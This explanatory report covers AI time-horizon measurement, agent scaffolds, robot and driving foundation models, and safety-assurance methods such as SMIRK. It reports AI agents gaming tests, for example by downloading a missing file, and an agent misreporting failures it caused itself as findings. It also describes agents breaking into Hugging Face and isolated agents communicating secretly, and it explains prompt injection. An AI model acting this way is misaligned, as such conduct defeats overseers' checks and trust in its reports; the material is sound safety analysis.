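METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes up the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested whether these are equal improvements, using METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that they are not.

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of t, the time a task takes humans, makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), that could be steep in some places and flat in others. All 26 models shared the curve, so it describes the tasks rather than any one model. In a second version, they also gave each task its own difficulty and allowed for related tasks tending to be similarly hard.

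The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for AI than one that takes a few minutes. If the curve were completely flat there, a model that could do half the 2-minute tasks could also do half the 30-minute tasks, and a tiny improvement would move its horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

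To test whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, the researchers repeatedly fitted the curves to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the remaining fifth. Both new versions beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the correction barely changes the recent figures.

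The study gives some support to METR's chart as a picture of general progress, and it doesn't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The second version assigns each model an ability score that doesn't involve minutes. After rescaling, those scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore have tracked software ability well even where its labels in minutes were misleading.

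The flat region also weakens any forecast that extends the line. The longest of the 228 tasks takes about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship should stay straight beyond that. If tasks of one to four weeks turned out to be about equally hard for AI, the horizon could rise sharply with little real progress. If difficulty instead rose unusually fast with task length, the horizon could stall while models kept improving.

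The researchers suggest that the time a task takes a person may not be the best measure for robots. A person can find a key in a full pocket in two seconds, while a robot may still fail after an hour.

Lewis (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but no measure of AI capability, including benchmark scores, has units like that. If so, whether AI appears to be "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall" depends partly on the chosen scale. A company with a particular job in mind can avoid much of the problem by measuring how often the model succeeds at that job.

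### How good are the human times?

METR's time horizons can only be as accurate as its figures for how long the tasks take people, and those figures are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR reported that, of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, only five had measured human times and the other 26 had estimates.

The measured times could be too long or too short. METR thinks they are probably too long, because the people it hired had never seen the projects before. A task that took them two hours would take a new hire about as long, but someone who knew the code might need much less time. But METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes a task look shorter than it is when people give up on it. Someone who gave up after six hours, for example, would presumably have needed more than six.

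ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how much errors in the human completion times affect the results. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 16-hour horizon could become 7 or 37 hours. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, because an error that affects all the human times equally shifts every model's horizon by the same factor. Whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people remains untested. If it did, the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the doubling time would also be wrong.

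The trend is therefore more reliable than any estimate of one model's time horizon, but a company deciding whether to give an agent a 16-hour job needs the estimate for that agent's model.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are also much neater than most real work. METR rates each task on 16 kinds of "messiness", and according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average task has 3.2 of them and none has more than eight. The tasks have a clear scope, need little outside context and are graded automatically. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

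In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap using figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal AI use. He calculated that at 80 per cent success, the horizons implied by extrapolating METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam derived the long horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than from METR's own tests of those models, and because the companies' tasks are of a different kind. But the direction fits METR's warnings, and a large gap would remain even if the ratios were several times too high.

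### Work that needs judgment

METR's November update included tasks that software cannot easily grade. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results depend on human opinion about what counts as good, so they are less clear-cut than a failed software test. The tasks also cover only two kinds of judgment, and neither is much like a practical decision such as whether to leave a parcel in the rain.

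Models have also struggled to come up with new research methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved at most 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These early results cover a single technique, and most human researchers would also fail to match a published success.

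Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work. The October round used six models and 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, received about as much background as a new hire would, and attempted each task once without help. Epoch AI graded the results against the criteria it would apply to an employee's work.

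In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65 per cent of the criteria. They could not necessarily do 65 per cent of the work, because Epoch AI would have rejected what they produced for every task or sent it back for revision, and the criteria they met may have been the easier ones. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Claude Fable 5.1 put too much information in a chart even after being given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style.

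In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six more models, including the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Again, none met the standard for employees.

Eleven tasks with one attempt each is a small sample, and it comes from a single research organisation with high standards for its publications. The October average also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch AI had dropped from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

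The most worrying error in the October round came from GPT-6 Astra. While running a small experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A colleague reading the report could catch that mistake, but a robot that misinterprets its own faults in the same way may act on the result before anyone checks it.

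## How is a model built into software agents, robots and cars?

A model by itself only turns tokens into more tokens. To make it act, developers connect its output to something that can carry out commands, such as a computer's terminal or a robot's motors, and feed the results back in. Coding agents have the simplest version of this loop, because almost everything in it is text.

### Repairing a failing test

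Suppose a program works out how far the delivery robot needs to stop, and one of its automatic tests fails. An engineer asks a coding agent to fix it. The scaffold starts by putting three things in the model's context: general instructions, the engineer's request, and a description of each available tool. Here the tools can run a command, open a file and edit a file. The job might then go like this:

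| Step | What the model outputs | What the scaffold does | What the scaffold adds to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to run the tests | Runs them on an isolated computer | One failure: the program gave 1 metre and the test expected 2 |
| 2 | A request to open the file with the formula | Opens it | The code, which divides the speed by twice the braking rate |
| 3 | An edit that squares the speed first | Checks that the agent may change this file, then saves it | Confirmation of the new line |
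| 4 | A request to run the tests again | Runs them | No failures |
| 5 | An explanation of the fix, with no tool request | Shows it to the engineer and stops | Nothing |

(The test used a speed of 2 metres per second and braking of 1 metre per second squared, so the right answer is 2²/2 = 2 metres.)

*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) calls this a Thought-Action-Observation loop, because the model usually writes out some reasoning before each request. The model only writes the request, as text in an agreed format, and the scaffold detects it and runs the tool. The model also keeps no record of earlier steps, so the scaffold has to supply the whole history each time.

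The model could also have made the test pass at step 3 by changing the expected answer to 1 metre. This is plausible, since K2-Horizon's agent passed a test by downloading the missing file. Writing "do not change the tests" in the instructions only makes such an edit less likely. The scaffold, however, can block the edit tool from changing test files, whatever the model outputs. Permissions like this are ordinary code that engineers can read and test, but they have to cover every route, because an agent with an unrestricted terminal can still change the test file by running a command.

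### When the context fills up

Long jobs involve more text than a model's context can hold. Kimi K3 accepts about one million tokens, while *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) puts the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, at about 300 million.

Even if an agent opens only the files it needs, its history keeps growing. Scaffolds therefore use compaction, which replaces the context with a shorter version. The simplest method deletes old tool results. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, the coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, summarise the context instead, according to Sandlund. Both methods lose information. If a summary of the robot's morning leaves out "never enter the yard at number 12", the model can't recover that rule from its context. To prevent this, a scaffold can store such rules separately and reinsert them after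 every summary. It can also give the model tools for saving notes outside the context and retrieving them later, which serve as long-term memory.

### Teams of agents

Dividing the job among several copies of the model is another way around the limit. Sandlund tested a minimal version of this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. Each agent had a context of only 8,000 tokens and two tools. One tool opened part of a document, and the other started a fresh copy of the agent with a written subtask. The agent that started the copy received only the copy's final answer.

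Sandlund fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of how to divide up work. To count something in a long document, an agent gave each half to a copy of itself, and the copies kept splitting the text until each had a piece small enough to process. Each copy then returned its count to the agent that had created it. Where order mattered, each agent instead updated a running result and passed it on with the rest of the document.

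On OOLONG-synth, a benchmark that requires combining facts from across a long document, the team scored fairly close to GPT-5.4, which had the entire document in its context.

| Document length | Team of small agents | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 tokens | 0.535 | 0.600 |
| 80,000 tokens | 0.561 | 0.539 |
| 160,000 tokens | 0.464 | 0.556 |
| 320,000 tokens | 0.470 | 0.479 |

Sandlund concludes that the small model matches GPT-5.4 on documents longer than 40,000 tokens. That slightly overstates the small model's performance at 160,000 tokens, but with only 30 questions per length, gaps of this size could easily be chance.

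Teams of agents can also lose information between members. In a task from another benchmark, the agents had to find the most common words in a document. Their score fell from 1.00 at 10,000 tokens to 0.18 at 320,000 because their way of combining partial results discarded too much information.

Frontier developers use much larger teams. Sandlund notes that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 to call subagents and OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Larger teams also need permissions that cover contact between agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation the following month found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board.

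### The same weights in a different scaffold

Changing the scaffold can make the same model better or worse at a task. Before any fine-tuning, the models Sandlund tried did better with the full document in context than with the two tools. They started copies of themselves only sporadically, and sometimes gave a copy the whole question instead of breaking it up. Claude Opus 4.6 started too many copies, which cost $300 on a test of 100 questions, and it still overcounted.

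Sandlund cites another scaffold, Recursive Language Models (2025), in which the model writes code to examine a document and calls itself on short excerpts. Models using it were better at finding and combining information than the same models without it, even when the documents fit in their context.

A scaffold can also let a model do work it otherwise couldn't. The ordinary loop alternates between thinking and acting, which doesn't suit an agent that must watch live video while it thinks. Yakushev and colleagues ran several copies of a Qwen model at once and gave them direct access to each other's attention memory. One copy could reason while another reported on the first copy's progress, without exchanging text. Without extra training, the models could follow streaming video, play video games and monitor computer systems in this scaffold. They could also write parts of it, though not yet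 reliably.

A test result therefore applies only to the combination of model and scaffold that was tested. If the delivery company changes how its scaffold summarises the context, it has changed the system, even though the model's weights stay the same.

### From words to movements

A terminal waits for a software agent's next command, but the surroundings of a robot on a pavement keep changing while its model computes. The robot's model also has to output movements, which are continuous quantities rather than words.

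RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, was an early vision-language-action model, a foundation model that takes in images and instructions and outputs movements for a robot or vehicle. Its developers turned a robot arm's movements into tokens by dividing each dimension of movement into 256 steps and giving each step a token. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes robot commands as "a special type of language".

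Generating one token at a time is slow for smooth, fast movement. A robot with two six-jointed arms, each with a gripper, needs 14 numbers for every step. If each number were a token, the model would have to run 700 times for one second of movement at 50 steps a second.

The American company Physical Intelligence took a different approach with π0 and its successors, which generate continuous motion. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a 2026 version with about 5 billion weights. Roughly 4 billion are in a vision-language model that processes the camera images and the instruction. A smaller transformer, called the action expert, uses that model's internal vectors to produce 50 steps of movement at once, by a method called flow matching.

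During training, the software mixes a recorded movement with random noise:

x = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × movement

At τ = 0, x is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the real movement. The network learns to predict the direction from one to the other, which is movement − noise. When the robot runs, the action expert starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions in five passes. Suppose the noise for one joint is 2.0 and the right value is 0.5. The direction is −1.5, so each pass changes the value by a fifth of that, or −0.3, and it goes from 2.0 to 1.7, 1.4, 1.1, 0.8 and finally 0.5. (In practice the predictions are imperfect and change a little at each pass.)

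Starting from noise lets the model produce any one of several good movements instead of their average. If half the demonstrations go left round a vase and half go right, a network that predicts the average will steer the robot into the vase. Flow matching avoids this because some starting points lead left and others lead right.

π0.7 also has a scaffold of sorts. A high-level model breaks a request like "clean the kitchen" into subtasks such as "open the fridge door". An image generator then produces a picture of what the scene should look like shortly afterwards, and refreshes it at least every four seconds. The prompt also specifies a speed, a quality score of 5 out of 5 and no mistakes. Those labels let the team train on failed and clumsy attempts without teaching the robot to copy them. On a laundry task, adding lower-quality recordings kept improving the model when they had labels, but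 could make it worse when they didn't. Of course, a prompt that specifies no mistakes doesn't guarantee that the robot will make none.

### Slow reasoning and fast control

Some robots combine networks that run at different speeds. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot with three:

| Network | Job | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Interprets the scene and the instruction, and sets goals | Slow |
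| System 1 | Turns camera, touch and joint data into target positions for every joint | 200 times a second |
| System 0 | Keeps the robot balanced and carries out the movements | 1,000 times a second |

System 2 sends System 1 vectors rather than a written plan. Engineers can record these vectors but cannot read them as instructions. In Figure's main demonstration, the robot emptied and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 separate actions without human help. It closed a drawer with its hip when its hands were full.

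System 0 has only 10 million weights and learned in simulation from more than 1,000 hours of human motion data. Figure reports that it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The old code was surely hard to check, but engineers could at least find the line that controlled a particular movement.

Google DeepMind also divides the work between models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presented a model for whole-body control in July. On the same day, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced another for understanding video, choosing tools and coordinating several robots. *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) noted that dexterity still lagged. In November the company released what it calls its most capable vision-language-action model, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents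 it as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety.

### Unfamiliar rooms and objects

In 2026, Figure ran the largest recent test in unfamiliar homes, using its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Park's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's report, gives the results by task. Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a model that had the same design and task-specific training but had not been pretrained on the company's large data set of human behaviour.

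| Task | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fold towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put away 13 to 15 toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

This is good evidence that broad pretraining helps robots cope with new places. The scoring was strict, since a single missed toy or any human intervention for safety counted as failure. If the robot had the same independent chance of failing on each of 14 toys, a 40 per cent success rate would mean it got about 94 per cent of individual toys right.

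However, the tasks themselves were not new, because Figure had fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each one, using data from other places. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) rightly points to the remaining gap between these results and dependable housework.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 without task-specific fine-tuning in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They report high success rates on sequences of three to six instructions. The model also folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial robot arms, although nobody had collected laundry data with them. It succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts, compared with 80.6 per cent for ten experienced human operators who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time.

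π0.7 could not simply follow an instruction to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a long task that was absent from its robot data. A person had to coach it through each step. The team then trained the high-level model on the coaching instructions, after which the robot could do the task alone about as well as with live coaching. The researchers admit that their training data is so broad that they often can't tell how new a test instruction really is.

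Independent tests of these models have been smaller, with weaker results. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) found that π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, succeeded on 24 per cent of attempts at unseen tasks. It succeeded in some attempts to close a microwave but failed in some attempts to close a laptop. Even on tasks from its training, its success rate ranged from 100 per cent at taking meat off a grill to zero at fitting a piece onto a square peg. In *Spatial Representation Distillation and Knowledge Routing for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a model with extra training in three-dimensional geometry succeeded in 18 of 30 trials with unfamiliar objects, against 14 of 30 without it. That difference is too small to show that the extra training helped.

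Most of this evidence concerns handling objects, which is only part of a delivery robot's job. *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?* (2026) says navigation is relatively underexplored, partly because good public data sets mostly cover manipulation. A company can't assume that a model that folds towels in unfamiliar bedrooms will also be able to navigate an unfamiliar street.

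Companies no longer have to train such a model themselves. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets developers upload their own data, fine-tune the company's model and run it in the cloud. The company plans to keep upgrading the models behind the service, so a robot maker needs to know when an upgrade replaces the model it tested.

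### Three designs for a self-driving car

A driving system can use no foundation model, use one as a component, or use one for the whole task, from camera input to steering.

| Design | At the junction | What engineers can inspect between camera and wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Modular pipeline | The detector reports a person in the road. If it has no category for hand signals, the planner stops and waits | A list of objects, their predicted movements and the planned path |
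| Foundation model inside a pipeline | The model reports that a worker is signalling the car to proceed. A separate planner decides what to do | The model's report, and the plan based on it |
| Single model | The model outputs a path through the junction | The path, and any explanation the model writes |

In a pipeline that contains a foundation model, the hard part is connecting the model to the planner. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that engineers should define much more than an output format. A report of "pedestrian ahead" should also include the person's position, the time for which it is valid, the evidence, the uncertainty and the conditions under which the model is reliable. It also needs a way to express "unknown", so that the planner doesn't treat a guess as a fact. This gives engineers something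 to test, but it can lose information. If the format has no field for hand signals, a pedestrian's wave won't reach the planner even if the foundation model recognised it.

SimLingo is a research system of the single-model type. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using a camera as its sensor, following instructions in ordinary language, and outputting both driving actions and a written commentary. It runs in a closed loop in CARLA, a driving simulator, meaning that its actions change what the camera captures next. A small steering error can therefore lead it into situations that a test on recorded video would never reach.

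Driving models of this type do well on CARLA's public leaderboard, which tests them on set routes in different traffic and weather. This shows they can complete simulated journeys, but real roads have people and faults that the simulator doesn't include.

Language also adds a hazard that older driving systems didn't have. A passenger might tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. SimLingo is supposed to reject dangerous instructions and follow safe ones, and the same instruction can be either, depending on the traffic. (Yu and colleagues build a safety argument around this.)

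They also suggest that the commentary can help passengers understand what the car is doing. It may well, but it is another output of the same model and could be wrong. The model could produce "I am stopping for the cyclist" when the car is stopping for another reason, or when it isn't stopping at all.

### A scale of dependence

A four-level scale can rank these systems by how much stands between a mistake by the model and a harmful action.

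| Level | What the model does | Example | What can stop a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design help | Helps engineers write requirements, code or tests | Drafts test scenarios for the delivery robot | Review and testing before the robot runs |
| 2. Run-time advice | Interprets a situation for a person or other software that decides | Reports that a worker is waving cars through | The person or software that decides |
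| 3. Planning under checks | Proposes actions that separate software can block | Proposes a route, while the scaffold blocks any that enters the road | The checks, for the mistakes they cover |
| 4. Direct control | Outputs movements that the system carries out | π0.7 moving a robot's arms | Mainly physical limits and simple motor controls |

Zheng and colleagues would keep foundation models away from direct control. They would use the models for perception, planning and engineering work, and have other tools check the output wherever possible. They also propose a backup controller that takes over in an emergency. This approach would lose some of what makes π0.7 and Helix attractive, because a checker that can only assess simple plans may block a clever but safe movement.

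The level depends on the system a model is built into, so the same weights can work at any level. It can also depend on which effects are being considered. The coding agent that repaired the stopping-distance program was at level 1 in its effects on the robot, since engineers could review its fix before installing it. In its effects on the computer where it ran commands, it was at level 3, or level 4 if nothing restricted those commands.

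A design can also be at a higher level in practice than on paper. If a remote operator approves every suggestion without checking it, the model that was meant to give advice is effectively in control. Adding more networks doesn't necessarily lower the level. Helix 02's System 0 keeps the robot balanced while carrying out System 1's movements, but a balanced robot can still pour boiling water in the wrong place.

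## Which assurance methods for earlier AI components still fit?

Engineers have an established way to assure a narrow component, such as the pedestrian detector in the older delivery robot. They work out how it could contribute to an accident, state what it must do to avoid that, collect suitable data, test the trained model against labelled examples, and install exactly the version they tested. Most of these steps still have some use for a frontier model, but several depend on the component having one defined function.

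### The routine for a narrow component

Assurance starts with hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm, such as a robot moving towards a person it has not detected. For each hazard, engineers write a safety requirement for the whole system and work out what each component must do to meet it. They also define the operational design domain, the operating conditions to which any claim that the system is safe is limited.

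*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the extra steps needed to assure a component that learns from data. Developers train the model on one data set, and independent testers check it on another that the developers did not have during training. If the model fails, the developers collect more data or revise the requirements. After release, the system must keep checking that the conditions its designers assumed still hold.

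Four standards cover different parts of this work for road vehicles.

| Standard | Main concern | What a developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Harm from faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug | Rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it, then apply stricter methods to the worse ones |
| ISO 21448 | Harm from a system that has no fault but isn't good enough for the situation, including foreseeable misuse | Search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, and reduce the risk from known and unknown ones |
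| UL 4600 | Autonomous products as a whole | Write a safety case, and track indicators of whether its claims stay true in use |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Derive safety requirements for the AI, show that the data suit them, and monitor the system after release |

A pedestrian detector can run exactly as its developers built it to and still fail to recognise someone in an unusual coat. ISO 21448 covers this kind of missed detection because it is not a fault as ISO 26262 defines the term.

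These standards leave developers to decide how to gather the evidence and how to argue that it is sufficient. The University of York's AMLAS process (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) gives more detailed guidance. Each of its six stages ends with a written argument, and the full process produces 34 pieces of documentation and evidence.

### SMIRK, from hazard to test result

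SMIRK is a driver-assistance system that brakes for pedestrians on country roads. A group of Swedish companies and researchers built it for a simulator and published its code, its data and a complete safety case for its machine-learning component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole process and warns against using SMIRK in a real car.

The team kept the operational design domain very small. The car drives at up to 70 kilometres per hour on a clearly marked country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

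When the radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to a neural network that detects pedestrians. If the network detects one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the object resembles the training data. It compresses the part of the image around the object, tries to rebuild it, and rejects the object if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. Simple rules provide a last check, for example that a pedestrian cannot be in midair. If the object passes all the checks, the car brakes.

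The team identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which is very severe, but the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which can also be fatal and which the driver has almost no chance of preventing. The table follows these hazards through the six AMLAS stages.

| Stage | What engineers do | Result for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Decide which safety requirements depend on the learned component | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
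| 2. Requirements | Turn them into measurable targets | For example, miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
| 3. Data | Specify, create and check the data | 185 GB of simulated images from 5,028 scenarios |
| 4. Training | Train a model and test it internally | A detector with about 7.5 million weights |
| 5. Verification | Have independent testers use unseen data | 208,884 images of people and objects absent from the training data |
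| 6. Deployment | Test the component inside the complete system | 38 simulated scenarios, plus randomly varied versions |

Engineers from a company that had not worked on the model ran the fifth stage. These are their main results.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss rate within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
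| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the anomaly detector, SMIRK produced too many false detections, partly because it misclassified pyramids as people. Adding the anomaly detector solved that problem but made SMIRK miss more real pedestrians. This may be a reasonable trade-off for a system that assists a driver, but a delivery robot with no human operator would need a different balance.

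The last row has two limits because the safety case contains a discrepancy. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1 per cent of sequences, while the results use a limit of 3 per cent. SMIRK's 2.3 per cent meets only the 3 per cent limit. An outside reader can find this mistake because the requirement is a number and the team published the counts.

### The construction worker

The published counts also show that adding the anomaly detector to SMIRK raised the number of misses by 2,762, all of them within 50 metres, and that 2,546 of those were images of a simulated construction worker. The other simulated people in the verification images were a businesswoman and a child, while the training images contained a casually dressed man, a woman in business-casual clothes and a businessman.

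Road workers are within SMIRK's operational design domain, so this is a gap between the conditions the engineers promised to cover and what the networks learned. Hodge and colleagues give a similar example. For a car sold in Europe, a rare European traffic sign is inside the domain, unlike a Chinese one, but the model may have seen too few pictures of it to learn it. They add that training can leave gaps even where the data were adequate.

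Under SMIRK's rules, an object that the anomaly detector rejects once stays rejected, so wrongly rejecting a pedestrian in a single image could stop the car from braking for that person at all. This did not happen in the system tests, where SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians, including four with the construction worker.

The car hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 tests, but both counted as passes because the requirement was to start braking. In one, a person 20 metres ahead ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and hit them at almost full speed.

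SMIRK illustrates the routine well, but it would be weak evidence for the safety of a real car. Its simulator contains only what somebody has scripted, so the network was exposed to very few things that could be mistaken for a person. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Even this tiny domain required a two-year project and a long safety case.

### The same steps with a frontier model

Now take the newer delivery robot, in which one frontier model proposes every action.

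Much of the hazard analysis still applies. Engineers know what the robot is for, so they can list the ways it could hurt someone on a pavement, whatever software it runs. Tracing each hazard back to the model is harder. SMIRK's detector could miss a person or report one who wasn't there, and those two errors accounted for nearly all the ways it could contribute to a hazard. The frontier model could cause a collision by misreading the scene, misunderstanding the customer or choosing a shortcut through a busy car park, and nobody can show that such a list is complete.

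If an agent has no set purpose, its possible harms can't be fully listed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, point out that such a system can cause harm through its capabilities as well as its failures. For example, an agent could find security flaws for a criminal without malfunctioning.

Testing against requirements still works for some of the robot's behaviour. "Never exceed six kilometres per hour" is still a precise requirement, and testers can ask a frontier model to report pedestrians and score it just as they scored SMIRK. But a requirement like "leave the parcel somewhere sensible" has no labelled correct answers to test against, and reasonable people may disagree about whether a wet doorstep is sensible. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that developers then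 tend to argue by comparison, for instance that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Those people or that software were often never formally certified either.

SMIRK did not have a full specification either. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so the team wrote "identify pedestrians" and relied on labelled images to show what counts as one. Many of a frontier model's decisions have neither a full specification nor labelled examples.

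The operational design domain comes under more strain. The company can still specify pavements, weather and light. But SMIRK's testers could also describe a scene with a pedestrian using six variables:

- the person's starting position
- the distance to the car
- the person's appearance
- the person's speed
- the angle of crossing
- the car's speed

The number of possible camera images was enormous for SMIRK as well, but the test was manageable because the engineers knew which differences between images mattered. Splitting each variable into a few ranges gave 2,430 combinations, and the team chose 25 scenarios that together included every pair of values.

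Nobody has such a list for written instructions. "Use the side door unless someone answers at the front" and "try the front, but they're usually in the garden" differ in ways that speeds and angles don't describe. The company could let customers choose from ten fixed instructions. That would make the domain testable again but remove some of the reason for using a frontier model.

Data requirements are unworkable for pretraining, but some still work for fine-tuning and testing. Borg and colleagues generated every image in their dataset, so they could require that the box marking each pedestrian be no more than 10 per cent too large, and check that it was. A company that buys a frontier model usually has no access to the pretraining data. Even when developers publish the data, as the K2-Horizon team did, nobody can inspect 15 trillion tokens for relevance to side doors. The buyer also can't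 prove that old test questions were absent from pretraining, but it can film new test scenes and set strict requirements for its own fine-tuning data.

The fifth stage, verification of the model by itself, loses much of its value. A test against a requirement shows whether the model can do the required task. That was nearly enough for SMIRK, because its detector only outputs boxes and confidence scores. Testers might not know how well it detected children, but they knew it could not produce any other kind of output. A frontier model can do things that its developers neither planned nor listed, and testers find them by trying. Even setting aside the statistical limits of testing, passing every required test gives little evidence about these other capabilities.

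Zheng and colleagues argue that a good benchmark score for a model doesn't establish that the integrated system is safe, because information and assumptions can get lost wherever one part hands over to another. These handovers make deployment testing both more important and harder.

SMIRK already had a mild version of this problem. Its testers scored each detection by dividing the area shared by the detector's box and the true box by the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose the true box covers 100 pixels, the detector's box covers 80, and they share 50. Together they cover 130 pixels, so the score is 0.38. This is below the pass mark of 0.5, so the testers would count a false detection, even though the box is on a real person and braking would be right.

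The software around SMIRK's networks also affected how well they worked. The anomaly detector couldn't reliably tell a cone from a pedestrian when the team gave it the entire image. It improved only when the software cropped the image to the object and stretched it to a standard shape. A frontier model's scaffold can change its behavior far more, so the tested version must include the prompts, tools and memory settings as well as the weights. SMIRK's detector was a 14-megabyte file that the team could freeze. The delivery company can also freeze an open-weight model, but it may have no control over a model that an outside supplier hosts and updates.

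### Instructions and data in one channel

SMIRK keeps its instructions separate from its data. The code determines when to brake and the camera supplies images, so a strange image can make the detector miss someone but can't give the car a new goal.

A language model has no such separation built in. The company's rules, the customer's request, the results from tools and any words in view of the camera all enter the model in the same sequence. Developers mark where each piece of text came from and train the model to give some sources priority, but this training only makes the model more likely to respect that priority. The model can therefore treat text in its surroundings as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection when an attacker causes it deliberately. Lee and colleagues mention it as an example of unexpected behaviour that emerges only in tests resembling real use.

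The robot can't ignore the text around it, because it has to read house numbers and notes like "bell broken, please knock". It should follow that instruction even though it comes from someone the company has never dealt with. A notice asking couriers to leave all parcels in an unlocked van might come from a building manager or a thief. To tell which, the model needs to infer who wrote the notice and whether that person has any authority over the delivery.

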